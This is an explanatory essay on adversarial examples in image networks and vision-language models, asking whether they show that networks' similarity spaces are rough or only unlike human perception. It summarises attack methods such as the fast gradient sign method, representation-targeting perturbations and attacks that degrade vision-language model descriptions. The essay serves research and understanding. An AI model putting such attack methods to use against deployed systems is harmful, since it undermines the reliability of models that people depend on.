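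c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The first term grows with the size of the change. The second term, the loss, shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. The number c sets the balance between them, and the researchers adjusted it to find a small change that still made the network give the wrong label. The search needs access to the network's weights because it follows the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel.

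The attack succeeded on every image and every network tested. One of the networks was AlexNet, whose win in the 2012 ImageNet competition did much to start the deep learning boom. Over 64 examples, the changes to its input images averaged about 0.0065 of the full brightness range, less than two steps on a 0–255 scale.

Random noise is far less effective than adversarial changes because the direction of a change matters most. One small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, correctly classified every handwritten digit it had learned from, even after researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 of the brightness range. Adversarial changes averaging only 0.058 made it misclassify every digit. In another comparison, half of the network's answers were still correct when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits.

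Some harmful directions are common to several networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of the adversarial images made for the first, against 2.4% of images with noise of similar size. When the adversarial changes were amplified to 0.1, its error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7% errors. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98% of the amplified images. These errors can't be accidents of a single training run, though how often they transferred varied a lot between pairs of networks.

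Szegedy and colleagues also asked where in the network the instability might arise. For each of AlexNet's eight layers, they calculated an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch a distance. The first layer's bound was 2.75, so stretching can begin there, and the largest was 11. Together, the eight bounds allow an almost 800,000-fold stretch, before counting the network's normalisation steps. The researchers cautioned that large upper bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would guarantee that there are none nearby.

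The caution is justified, since the slope around a given image can be far smaller than such a bound, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) instead uses actual inputs to compute lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, computing the bound on adversarially perturbed images often didn't raise it and never raised it much, even though the networks' loss increased significantly. This suggests that the network is probably already steep at the original photograph, in a direction that ordinary variation seldom takes. Attacks don't usually seem to work by finding a much steeper place nearby. The evidence is imperfect, because the lower bound depends on the steepest place in the whole sample and could miss sharp increases in slope near other images.

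### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, whose output changes at a constant rate. Researchers had earlier speculated that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

Consider a single unit that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. If the weights have an average size of m, the unit's output rises by

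ε × m × n

For a colour image with 150,528 values, an ε of one brightness step and an m of 0.01, the shift is

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

With random signs, most of the contributions would cancel out, and the typical shift would be

(1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015

The chosen pattern is therefore about 388 times as effective as a random one of the same strength. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, which holds if all the weights are the same size. If the weights followed a bell curve, the ratio would be about 310.

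For comparison, suppose two unrelated photographs differ by a quarter of the brightness range at a typical pixel, and the unit's weights have no particular relation to photographs. Swapping one photograph for the other would then shift the unit by about 1. Training makes real units respond more strongly to photographs than this, but the calculation shows how an invisible change could move a unit further than a new picture does.

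This unit has the same slope everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant is only about 3.9. The perturbation is invisible because it changes each pixel so little, but its Euclidean length is about 1.5 times the brightness range. Multiplying 3.9 by 1.5 gives the shift of 5.9. So a function can be smooth, with a modest Lipschitz constant, and still respond strongly to a change nobody can see.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this idea to build the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little computation. It calculates whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the network's loss, then, in a single step, moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε at 0.25 of the brightness range, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change that large is easy to see, though people can still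 read the digits. On a photograph, a change of roughly one brightness step was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network. Training on random noise barely helped, as a network trained that way still misclassified more than 86% of the attacked digits.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear account. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. The straight line from a photograph to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, and a line in the attack's direction crosses more of them than a line in a random direction. This contradicts the strict version of the linear account, under which the network should behave as one linear function along the whole line.

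This refutes the strict version but not a looser one, because a function can bend many times and still rise at a roughly constant rate. The success of a one-step attack suggests that trained networks often behave this way, at least over short distances.

Vision researchers had been using distances between network representations to approximate perceptual distance. Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote that the resemblance between the two is "clearly flawed" if images with no measurable perceptual difference fall into completely different classes. This comes close to the third premise of the argument against smoothness, but their evidence was still about classes.

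### Changed labels and displaced representations

A small displacement can change the label. If the photograph of the bus lies 1 unit from the boundary with "ostrich", and unrelated photographs are typically 100 units apart, moving the bus photograph 1.1 units could change its label but leave it among the same neighbours.

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) attacked the representation directly. They adjusted the pixels of a source image to bring its representation in a chosen hidden layer as close as possible to that of a "guide" image from a different class. They usually allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10 brightness steps out of 255. The optimisation did not use labels.

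Most of the experiments used Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, and targeted its last hidden layer. Sabour and colleagues measured success by dividing the altered image's distance from the guide by the source's distance from the guide. A ratio of 1 means no progress, and 0 means a perfect imitation. If the source and guide start 100 units apart, a ratio of 0.3 puts the altered image 30 units from the guide and at least 70 from the source. Across more than 20,000 pairs, a budget of only 5 steps brought the ratio below 0.8 in all but 0.1% of cases.

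With a budget of 10 steps, changes that people could hardly see moved 92% of the images further from their source in the network's representation than two images of the source's class typically are from each other.

The altered images also usually shared the guide's nearest neighbours. For 100 source and guide pairs, Sabour and colleagues found the three training images, excluding the guide, whose representations were nearest to the altered image's. All three were also the guide's nearest neighbours in 71% of cases for Caffenet, 87% for GoogLeNet and 91% for a network trained to recognise places. In statistical tests, the new representations looked like ordinary members of the guide's neighbourhood. If a higher-order mechanism of the kind Lau and colleagues propose had access only to these representations, it would have nothing to indicate that the picture showed something else.

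Early layers were harder to attack, and the researchers had to allow larger pixel changes when they targeted them. The altered images came closer to their guides in the later layers. The researchers also reconstructed pictures from their representations. After an attack on Caffenet's third convolutional layer, the reconstruction from that layer mixed the source and the guide. After attacks on later layers, it looked more like the guide. So the answer depends on which layer is the right counterpart of sensory cortex. The largest displacements are in a layer one step before the labels, and most theorists would probably look for sensory qualities in earlier layers.

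The evidence about human perception is also weaker than the evidence about the network. Sabour and colleagues judged by eye that a change of 10 steps was negligible, and acknowledge that the largest pixel change is not the best measure of what people can discriminate. Quality space theory calls for a forced-choice test, in which people might detect some of these changes. But the network's representation moves so far that a few detectable pairs would hardly matter. Two images that people can only just tell apart should be close neighbours, and the network puts them as far apart as pictures of different things.

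### Features that share directions

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that let an attacker do so much damage. One proposed reason, which Goodfellow's account does not mention, is that networks store more features than they have room for. (Another, about real but imperceptible patterns in photographs, belongs with the question of whose similarity space the network has.)

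A feature here is a property that the network represents, such as fur or wheels. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in a layer's representation space. The representation h of an image is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another. If the layer stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates others. This arrangement, called superposition, works well enough on ordinary images because each image contains only a few of the features.

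A small example shows how an attacker can exploit the overlap. Suppose a network must decide which of four classes has the most evidence, but has only two dimensions in which to store the evidence. It represents cat and car as opposite directions along a horizontal axis, and dog and boat as opposite directions along a vertical one:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Boat | Horizontal (cat − car) | Vertical (dog − boat) | Answer |
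|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | cat |
| After the attack | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.36 | dog |

The attacker has changed each kind of evidence by 0.13. There is still more evidence for a cat than for a dog, but the network outputs "dog". Half of the effect comes from adding evidence for a car and removing evidence for a boat, neither of which should affect the choice between cat and dog. With four dimensions, each class would have its own axis, and the output could not change from cat to dog until there was more evidence for a dog than for a cat.

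Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on a task like this. They derived the perturbation that would best exploit the overlaps, then ran a standard attack that had no access to this result. The two perturbations had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with ninety classes in thirty dimensions.

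Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review this work and describe a control in which Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes. The network learned directions at right angles to one another, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In other tests, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Similar arrangements could therefore partly explain why Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial digits fooled more than one network.

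Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suspect that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, and controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, since rarer features are easier to pack together. Vulnerability generally rose as the networks packed in more features per dimension, but it dipped markedly when the features settled into opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis also tested the link in the other direction and found that training the networks to resist attack reduced the number of features per dimension.

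In these toy networks the evidence is causal, because the experimenters know what the features are and can change how they overlap. Nobody knows the full list of features in a realistic image network, and there is no established way to change its superposition without changing anything else. Stevinson and colleagues studied vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer inserted just before the labels. Shi and colleagues report that the pattern of the attacks correlated more strongly with the overlaps between classes as this layer became narrower. This result fits the theory, but it is a correlation and concerns only the directions that the final layer uses to read out each class.

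Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly in ResNet18, a standard image network. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately for versions of ResNet18 that resisted attack, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they can't think of another explanation, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the alternatives. A second result fits the theory better. In the last stage of the ordinary network, images produced by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did, although a weaker attack produced almost no increase.

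Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from how its activity is spread over them. If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attack should reduce this number. The number fell by up to 60% for hard tasks and small networks, but it rose for easy tasks and large networks, in some cases doubling. In ResNet18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deeper layers gained up to four times as many.

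The two ResNet18 results used different images and different measures, so they may not conflict. A network could also have more features but arrange them so that their overlaps do less harm, as the dip in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks suggests. The evidence establishes that superposition can cause vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues describe it as sufficient but not necessary, and nobody has yet shown how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image networks it explains.

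### Competition between units

Superposition involves a different kind of sparseness from the sparse coding that Lau and colleagues' theory requires. It depends on sparse features, meaning that few of them are present in any one image. Each feature may still involve many units, so the network's activity can be dense. In sparse coding, few units respond to any one stimulus. Even if superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability, it does not follow that sparse coding does too.

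Units in an ordinary layer compute their responses independently, but units in a sparse-coding layer compete. Active units suppress others that respond to similar patterns, until only a small group that accounts for the input remains active.

Suppose two units have preferred patterns that overlap by 0.6, and the input matches the second unit's pattern exactly. In an ordinary layer, the second unit responds with 1 and the first with 0.6, although the first unit's pattern is absent. If the units compete, the second unit reduces the first unit's response by 0.6, to 0. An attacker who relies on such unwanted responses therefore gains less.

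In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) found that units with this kind of competition were more selective, and more resistant to adversarial perturbations, than units that each apply a fixed function on their own. Perturbations that did change a unit's response tended to resemble the pattern that the unit responds to most strongly, so they were less likely to be visually meaningless. Bereska and colleagues cite separate work in which suppression between neighbouring units also made networks more robust. Szegedy and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2013. Of the networks they tested on digits, one built on a sparse autoencoder seemed the most resistant to adversarial images made for other networks, though it was not immune.

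So sparse activity can help with one part of smoothness, by reducing the response to changes that people don't notice, but it does not guarantee graded similarity. In a code with a single winner, like the mantis shrimp's, small perturbations may have no effect until they suddenly switch the winner. The experiments also measured resistance to attack, which a categorical code could achieve by ignoring most differences between stimuli.

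### Vision-language models

AlexNet and CaffeNet are very old, and image encoders today are often the first stage of a vision-language model. The encoder turns a picture into a series of representations, which a language model uses to describe the picture or answer questions about it.

Newer designs are still vulnerable. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, attacked three open-weight models (Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5). They asked each model what an image showed, then altered the image to make the answer worse. They used 100 ImageNet photographs for each combination of attack method and perturbation budget. The budgets ran from 0.002 to 0.005 on the usual scale of 0 to 1, or about 0.5 to 1.25 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Saving the image in an 8-bit format would remove some changes that small.

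At the lowest budget, the models' descriptions generally kept their meaning. As the budget increased, they became less like the descriptions of the unaltered photographs. Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions deteriorated most and Gemma-3's least.

Like Sabour and colleagues' method, the attack works on hidden representations, pushing those of the altered image away from those of the original in every block of the image encoder and the language model. But the researchers measured success by comparing the wording and meaning of the descriptions. A worse description shows that the displacement was large enough to affect the output, but not whether the altered photograph's representation is further from the original's than that of a different photograph of the same object would be. That comparison made Sabour and colleagues' result so informative. The attack also acts on the whole model, so the results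 can't show how much of the damage arises in the image encoder.

The attack is also designed to cause the opposite failure, in which the network represents different pictures as almost the same. Each linear step in a network stretches its input in some directions and shrinks it almost to nothing in others. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues steered the representations towards the directions that the next step nearly erases, and this did more damage than displacement alone. Representations also tended to drift towards these directions under attacks that weren't designed to push them there. If two pictures differ mainly along such directions, the next layer will barely distinguish them, which violates the lower limit in the two-sided Lipschitz condition.

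Qwen2.5-VL had the largest share of these nearly erased directions and Gemma-3 the smallest, which matches how badly their descriptions deteriorated. That match could be a coincidence, since there are only three models and they differ in many other ways. All three are also fairly small and date from 2023 to 2025, so the size of the effect may be different in the largest current models.

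## Is the network's space rough, or only different from ours?

Quality space theory measures distance by what the subject can tell apart. A network that labels one photograph "school bus" and its altered copy "ostrich" tells them apart very easily, so if the network has a quality space, the two images must lie far apart in it. The theory would then predict the large displacements that Sabour and colleagues measured, and the third premise of the argument would be false, because the images are indiscriminable to people but not to the network.

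The objection that the network's space is only different from ours is more serious than any dispute over the experiments, because it holds even if all their results are correct. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* makes a comparison with colour vision. Many animals are tetrachromats, which have one more kind of colour-detecting cell than people do. Plumage that looks uniformly dark to us may have strong contrasts for a tetrachromatic bird. The bird has a different colour space, in which those patches are far apart, and nobody would conclude from this that it codes colour roughly.

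Adversarial examples may mean that the network's space is rough, with responses that change abruptly even when we measure the difference between images by how well the network itself can tell them apart. But the space could also be as regular as a human one and only arranged around other properties of images.

### Perceptually continuous for whom?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives both readings in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, slides he presented to a reading group in November 2014. In one heading, he writes that the learned classifier "isn't perceptually continuous", which suggests roughness. But on a later slide, titled "what it is like to be an autoencoder?", he points out that people can't distinguish adversarial pairs while the networks can, and concludes that the human feature space is very different from the network's.

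He then asks what adversarial examples would look like for humans, and suggests an online experiment to find out. On one reading of the question, an experimenter would use the network's measure of similarity to look for changes that are small by that measure but make the picture look very different to a person. Relative to the network's space, human vision would then be the system that jumps sharply in response to small changes.

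Shalizi also suggests a cause that fits better with the network's space being rough. Training rewards correct answers on the training images, which are far apart in the space of all possible images, and nothing in ordinary training penalises sharp changes between them. If that is the whole explanation, the directions in which a network is most sensitive should be accidental and carry no information about real photographs. If the network's space is regular but different from ours, those directions should be informative.

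### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over images. The feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary makes the most damaging allowed change δ to each image:

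E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. It helps with ordinary photographs, but a small perturbation can reverse what it indicates.

To find out whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
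2. For each training photograph they picked a target class, then altered the pixels slightly until the network assigned the photograph to that class.
3. They labelled the altered photograph with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "frog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these altered photographs alone.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

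The new network learned a good deal that helps with real photographs. It should have learned nothing of the kind if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the original network. The table gives its accuracy on the unaltered test photographs for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
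| Altered, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the version in the bottom row, every dog is labeled "frog", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs. The new network still got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

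Ilyas and colleagues conclude that photographs contain faint patterns that predict what the photographs show, and that networks use these patterns because training rewards anything that improves accuracy. In a simplified mathematical model, they trace adversarial vulnerability to a mismatch between the distance measure that limits the attacker and the one implied by the statistics of the data.

A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose two classes of image differ in two measurements. A conspicuous one averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, the conspicuous measurement gives the right answer 84% of the time and the faint one 98%. The best classifier combines them as

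score = conspicuous + 40 × faint

and gives a typical member of the positive class 1 + 4 = 5. Moving the faint measurement from 0.1 to −0.1 lowers the score to −3 and changes the answer. Moving the conspicuous one all the way from 1 to −1 leaves the score at 3, and the answer stays the same. The invisible change covers four standard deviations and the visible one only two. A system that measured similarity by these statistics would be right to treat the invisible change as the larger.

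Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". In their view, networks use highly predictive features that happen to be fragile under a notion of similarity that people chose.

### Shared patterns and private quirks

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies to this work published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) checked whether visible information had leaked into the perturbations. He trained a simple linear model using only ten robust features. Trained on the random-target photographs, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set, so part of the 63.3% comes from visible information. Trained on the fixed-target photographs, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. The original fixed-target result is therefore more reliable, even though its accuracy is lower.

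Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that wrong labels can teach a network even without perturbations. He trained a network briefly, had it label its own training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A second network, trained only on those images with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace argues that the errors reveal how the first network sorts images, and that the second learns to sort them the same way. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted this and replied that copying a network's features helps with real photographs only if the features are useful. That seems right, but Wallace's result means that a network's ability to learn from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of invisible patterns.

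The most damaging reply is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran designed an attack to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still classified the image correctly. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its images fooled a freshly trained network. For a standard attack, those figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with images from his attack, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. It had learned to match the visible shapes to their shifted labels and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

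Nakkiran also constructed a case where the only problem is roughness. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black and white are 2 apart, a simple classifier for this task could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 such images, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had bent its boundaries around the mislabelled images, which made its output steep nearly everywhere. Sensitivity to a subtle pattern can't explain the result, because the images contain none.

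Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and said they had never meant to claim otherwise. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each kind is for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained four more copies of the network from different starting weights and scored each successful adversarial image by how far it shifted the copies' combined answer. A score of 1 means the copies respond as they would to a real change of class, and a score near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of the original network.

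| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

The smallest perturbations that work mostly exploit quirks, while larger ones mostly exploit patterns that all the copies respond to. Whether the network's space looks rough or only different from ours therefore depends on the perturbation budget.

Agreement among copies doesn't prove that the patterns matter to anything except networks of that sort. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers and used them to train networks by other methods, including contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to represent altered versions of an image similarly. On CIFAR-10, the robust features gave 79% of the accuracy that contrastive learning achieves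 with ordinary images, and the non-robust features gave 43%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. The test somewhat favors classifiers, because the features came from them. A network trained by contrastive learning may well have non-robust features of its own.

Researchers also disagree about where the shared patterns come from. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain the relabelling result. They suggest that the altered photographs carry traces of useful, overlapping features in combinations that no unaltered photograph contains, but they did not test this interpretation on relabelled images. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with the larger patterns that people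 recognise. If so, the network's space may be less different from ours than the perturbations make it look.

### Artefacts and alien features

Buckner doubts that every feature must be either signal or noise. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, reliably indicates where the light is coming from, but the camera produces it, and the scene contains no such streaks. The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is similar. An approximation built from smooth waves overshoots wherever the original signal jumps, so the overshoot shows where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's value. Non-robust features could be artefacts of this kind, useful for prediction but created by the way the network processes images. They could also be real features that only a perceiver unlike us can detect, like the contrasts in the bird's plumage.

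Buckner proposes several ways to find out. Researchers could trace each type of feature to the design choices that produce it. They could check whether very different methods find the same feature, since an artefact of one method should not appear in the others. They could also test whether acting on the feature changes anything in the world. Experiments so far have only partly carried out the second check. The patterns persist when the starting weights change, and Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of other designs could learn from them, but the patterns become considerably less useful when the learning method changes.

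Whether non-robust features are artefacts matters a lot for science, but less for quality spaces. A migraine aura is an artefact, as Buckner says, yet it has a qualitative character. Human colour experience also depends heavily on the visual system, which is why people can disagree about the colour of a dress in a photograph. A quality space has to capture the differences its subject can detect, whether or not they match anything in the world. So even if every non-robust feature were an artefact, each could still be a dimension of a regular space, provided the network responded to it consistently and by degrees.

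### What can a network tell apart?

The objection assumes that the network discriminates between the two images of an adversarial pair, usually because it labels them differently. But labels are a poor measure of discrimination. An image classifier gives the same label to a red bus in the rain and a yellow bus in the sun, although its hidden layers represent them differently. Sharing a label is also transitive, unlike indiscriminability in people.

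Non-transitivity seems to make the identity of qualities incoherent, because two shades can look different although each looks the same as a third. Nelson Goodman proposed a solution in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), which Clark adopted. Two qualities that match each other are identical only if they also match exactly the same other qualities.

Suppose a person can tell two images apart only when the strength of an adversarial pattern differs between them by more than 10 units. The original photograph has strength 0, the adversarial copy 8, and a third image 15. The person cannot tell 0 from 8, or 8 from 15, but can tell 0 from 15. By Goodman's test, the original and its copy differ in quality even for this person, because the third image matches the copy but not the original. They occupy separate points less than one just noticeable difference apart. Rosenthal's overlapping regions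 would also be close but distinct.

Applying the same procedure to a network requires a threshold, and a standard network has no obvious one. Human thresholds exist partly because neural responses vary between trials, but the network normally produces the same activations each time it processes the same image. A sensitive enough comparison could therefore separate any two images whose activations differ at all, including a photograph and a copy with a little random noise. To measure just noticeable differences in a network, an experimenter has to add noise or train an extra output that judges whether two images are the same, and the resulting space will depend on these choices.

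The answer also depends on the layer, and the same difficulty arises in brains. *Quality space computations for consciousness*, by Fleming and Shea, discusses a finding that researchers can tell which colour a person is seeing from activity in both V1, an early visual area, and V4, a later one, but the distances between activity patterns match the colour quality space only in V4. A stage can therefore contain the information needed to tell two stimuli apart even if its distances are a poor guide to how similar they look.

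Engstrom and colleagues measured the equivalent for adversarial changes. They found the largest shift that a small perturbation could cause in an image's representation at each of several early layers, and divided it by the typical distance between the representations of two images. The early layers of AlexNet and VGG, another older network, were almost as stable as those of a ResNet-50 trained to resist attack, even though small perturbations easily change the labels that AlexNet and VGG give. In such a network, an image and its adversarial version may be close together in an early layer and far apart in a late one. Anyone who argues that the network's space is only different from ours would then have to say which layer's discriminations count as the network's own.

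### Different pictures that a network treats alike

Networks also label images that people cannot recognise at all, with 99.99% confidence in examples from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). Some of these images look like television static, and the network calls them lions. The researchers produced the images with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary images and keep the most successful, and with a method that follows the network's gradients. Shalizi put this result beside the original adversarial examples and concluded that the boundaries people draw between kinds of image are "nothing at all like" those of the networks.

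The static and a photographed lion can share a label and still differ inside the network. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a much stricter comparison, in which two images must match on the scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers built a network in which every step is reversible, so the input can be recovered exactly from the output. Some of the output values serve as class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored values from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. They got similar results from an ordinary ResNet-152 by searching for pixels that produced the desired scores.

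This network's scores can be the same for pictures of entirely different things, but its full output differs for every pair of different images because the network discards nothing. Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the values that the main classifier ignores, using an artificial task of deciding which of two spheres a point lies on. The second classifier detected changes that the main one missed. Testing what a network discriminates can therefore give three different results, depending on whether the test uses the network's label, the distances in its layers or a comparison trained on those layers.

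Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the relevant evidence. Defences against small perturbations may make this worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to withstand such perturbations were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes that alter what an image shows.

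These invariances are not in themselves roughness, since human vision also treats different stimuli alike. A suitable mixture of red and green light looks the same to us as pure yellow light, though an animal with other colour receptors might see the two as quite different. Physically different stimuli that a system represents as the same are called metamers, and the metamers of networks have since been used to test how closely their spaces resemble human ones. But the invariances do rule out one simple version of the different-space reading, that a network sees what people see and is just more sensitive, because it is more sensitive than people in some directions and much less sensitive in others.

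*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) connects the two mismatches. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images found for one class varied along about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary along about 10. Most of the images still looked like noise. The researchers infer that each class takes up nearly the whole space of images, so any picture is a short distance from every class. That would explain both the static classified as a lion and the bus classified as an ostrich.

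The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs, but people would also accept drawings, cats seen through static and many other images as a cat. The search also starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so if it moves only a short distance, the results will vary in nearly as many ways as the noise did. The informative finding is that the distance is short, and in the tests it shrank towards zero for the networks whose classes had the most dimensions.

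### What would separate the two readings

If every image has a neighbour of every class, whether the network's space is rough depends on how distance is measured. The case for roughness is good if distance is measured in pixels, because a code that goes from bus to ostrich within a tiny region seems to leave no room for the graded generalisation that Lau and colleagues expect of smooth codes. But if the network can distinguish 200 steps between the bus and its altered copy, the change is gradual by the network's own measure, and graded generalisation could work well along the way.

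Crawford and colleagues come closest to separating the two readings by experiment. They applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to adversarial images. Images from a standard attack with a large budget kept their wrong label 95% of the time, which suggests that they sit in a broad region of the network's space. Images made to fool one network but not its copies returned to the correct label 86% of the time, so they sit on narrow spikes. The researchers then trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours networks whose errors stay low when their weights change slightly. This removed much of the roughness: with perturbations of one brightness step, the share of successful attacks that left the copies almost unaffected (a score below 0.01) fell from 23.1% to 0.5%. The difference from human vision remained, because the perturbation needed to exploit the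 shared patterns stayed at about 0.013 of the brightness range.

These tests still rely on labels. A decisive experiment would measure the network's own just-noticeable differences. The experimenter would choose a layer, add a fixed amount of noise to its activations, and train an output to classify pairs of ordinary images as same or different. They would count the distinguishable steps from a photograph to its adversarial copy, and from the same photograph to an ordinary picture of something else. Finally, they would train the network to give a new response to the original photograph and record how quickly that response weakens along each path.

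No published study appears to have done all of this. If the network's space is only different from ours, the response should fade at about the same rate per step on both paths, and the number of steps should be roughly the same for networks trained from other starting weights. If the space is rough, the response on the adversarial path should collapse within a step or two, or vanish, return and vanish again, and the number of steps should vary between networks.

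## Does human vision have the same sharp jumps?

The argument from adversarial examples depends on human perception being smooth where networks are rough. In one sense this is true by definition, since two images that someone cannot tell apart are always close in that person's quality space. But human vision could still be uneven if a small change to the pixels made a large difference to what someone sees, or if a change that nobody notices strongly affected neurons in the visual system.

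The evidence on whether human vision has the same sharp jumps is mixed. The changes that alter what people see are roughly ten times larger than those that fool ordinary networks, and they are different changes.

### Guessing the machine's label

Some psychologists think adversarial images make more sense to people than it first appears. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) describe eight online experiments with five published sets of such images. They told most participants that a machine had labelled the images and asked them to guess the machine's labels. The first experiment used 48 of the abstract patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool networks, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet labels a bagel. Given a choice between AlexNet's label and a random one, participants picked AlexNet's 74% of the time.

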